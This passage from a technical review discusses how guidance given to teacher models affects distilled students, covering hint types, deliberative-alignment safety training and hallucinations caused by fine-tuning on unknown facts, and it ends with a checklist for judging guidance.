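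Yu, Han and colleagues say the rules help because they target the student's common mistakes. The ProofWriter results support this. With a Qwen3-4B teacher, missing "for all" symbols fell by 21.9 points under the matching rule and by 12.4 without guidance. But on ProverQA, the rule about names worked best with the same teacher, even though naming errors affected only 2.8% of attempts before training. Those errors then rose by 1.4 points. The rules also tended to lower the score when the researchers put them in the untrained student's prompt. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than correcting the mistake a rule targets.

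Instance-specific guidance also did little harm when it was only a label. In a version of the task where the student judged the conclusion directly, showing the teacher the correct verdict changed the on-policy score by −1.2 to +3.4 points. These tests used only familiar datasets.

### Hints the student could have thought of

Some guidance is specific to one problem, but the student could still work it out alone. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) notes that a reference solution combines reusable mathematical relations with a particular answer, order and wording. In the counting problem, a student could notice unaided that the sum counts some numbers twice, even if it could not immediately say that there are 8 of them.

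In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a solution they revealed during training. They used Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student, with general, reasoning and coding problems. The table gives the student's scores on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and LiveBench, a mixed benchmark.

| Guidance during training | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
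| Steps, with the working | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Steps, without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Short summary | 65.8 | 43.6 |
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |

Guidance that listed the steps without the working added 8.3 and 10.4 points, and including the working removed almost all of that gain. Guidance that gave only the final answer was worse than no guidance.

These gains also depended on the training method. In ordinary on-policy distillation, giving only the teacher a list of steps without the working produced a small early gain followed by a decline. DOPD shows the hint $h$ to a copy of the student as well, and measures how far the two models still disagree about each token:

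$$\mathcal{A}_n = \big|\log p_T(y_n \mid x, h, y_{<n}) - \log p_S(y_n \mid x, h, y_{<n})\big|.$$

Since both models see the hint, a large gap suggests that the teacher has a skill the student lacks, though it could also mean that the larger model makes better use of the hint. DOPD trains at full strength where the gap is above average and the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and it trains more weakly elsewhere. In a test with ordinary distillation, ignoring the 20% of tokens with the largest gaps halved the improvement after 100 steps, while ignoring a random 20% made little difference.

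General hints are not always best. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used OPSD to train three Qwen3 models on competition mathematics, with guidance ranging from a full solution down to just the problem's category.

| What the teacher saw | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| General framing of the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
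| Problem category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The smallest model did best with the full solution, and each larger model did best with a different kind of hint. The differences are small, and each score averages the best results from any point in training. The teacher also used thinking mode while the student answered directly, and in the earlier audits this mismatch raised accuracy without any guidance. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) found that a solution to the wrong problem could work better than a solution to the correct one.

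Detailed guidance can also help agents. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares 16 forms of guidance on three agent benchmarks. Observations from the environment, strategies that address mistakes, and detailed reference runs often improved the student models.

### Safety rules

Safety training is an important use of shared guidance. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a method that Guan and colleagues developed to teach models a written safety specification and how to reason about it. OpenAI used it for its o-series reasoning models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the usual procedure:

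1. A reasoning model receives a user's request together with the relevant safety rules, and writes its reasoning and a reply.
2. Developers delete the rules from the prompt.
3. A reward model filters the results.
4. SFT trains the student on the request, reasoning and reply, often followed by reinforcement learning.

If the argument about shared guidance is right, this can work, because the rules are the same in training and in use. A student can learn to recall that a policy forbids a certain kind of help, though it could not recall the 8 in a new counting problem. If the developer changes the policy, however, the student keeps the old rules until the developer retrains it.

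One part of the guidance does vary between examples. Pathmanathan and Huang select the rules using each request's safety-category label, so the writer effectively sees that label. A student can usually infer the category from the request, but on borderline requests the writer's reasoning may sound more certain than the request alone justifies.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deliberative alignment outperformed earlier safety methods and that two later datasets, SafeChain and STAR-1, follow a similar strategy. It also cites a study in which training on simple reasoning made models comparably safe, so students may not need long discussions of the rules.

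Pathmanathan and Huang tested the procedure with 7 teachers and 6 students. A larger or safer teacher did not always produce a safer student. Weak teachers also damaged their students' general ability. For example, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost about half its score on general tests after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The students also applied what they had learned inconsistently. For many requests that had drawn an unsafe reply, more than half of eight new replies were safe. Unsafe replies tended to be closer to what the student would have written before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight replies and chose the one whose internal activations least resembled those of the original model. This method reduced the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks and still helped after reinforcement learning, but it also lowered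 scores by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU.

Deleting the specification doesn't create an information gap, but the student can still behave unsafely because SFT on good replies does not reliably remove the old behaviour.

### Facts the student does not know

A writer's knowledge can also act as hidden guidance. Suppose a training set contains questions about when various village mills opened, and the writer knows all the dates. The student has never read about these mills, and the dates are spread evenly over 100 years. With enough repetition, the student can memorise the dates in the training set, but when asked about another mill, its best prediction gives each year a probability of 1%. It has still learned to answer such questions with a year, so it will name one and be wrong 99% of the time.

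In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate more. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with a control. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts it already knew. Accuracy rose to 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. In the control, where the training set contained only known facts, accuracy remained stable.

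This experiment shows forgetting, since the model lost access to facts it had known, but guessing is a separate problem. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions the same way as the unfamiliar examples in their training data. It also cites work that found newly learned names became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

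*Stick to What You Know* (2026) studies knowledge-aligned SFT, a remedy that matches the training text to what the model already knows. It also describes methods that limit how much fine-tuning can disturb stored facts, and one that teaches the relevant facts through further pretraining before SFT. A developer who wants the model to learn new facts can use context distillation, which *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* uses to store facts from ordinary documents.

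### Judging guidance before training

A developer can assess a proposed kind of guidance with five questions, stopping at the first yes:

1. **Will it be the same whenever the model is used?** A system prompt will be, so the student can store it.
2. **Can the student infer it from its input?** The developer can ask the untrained student to produce the guidance itself. It may identify the safety category of most requests, and the developer can keep the examples where it succeeds.
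3. **Can the student find it by acting?** A household robot can find a mug by opening cupboards. As Choudhury and Sodhi's results suggest, the demonstrations must then include the search.
4. **Is it a fact the student can learn separately?** The developer can teach the opening date of a mill from documents first, or drop the example.
5. **Can a program use it to check an attempt?** The answer 33 can serve this purpose without appearing in the prompt of whoever writes the solution.

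If every answer is no, the developer should leave the guidance out.

A small trial can test guidance that passes one of the first four questions by comparing students trained with and without it, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Quicker measures are less dependable. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* warns that leaked information can change a teacher's performance without helping the student. Choosing guidance by error-step KL contrast, a score based on the divergence between teacher and student at the student's mistakes, worked better than choosing at random, but choosing by reverse KL alone could favour misleading guidance. Tian and colleagues likewise found that the full solution moved the teacher furthest from the student at every model size, but gave the best average only for the smallest model.
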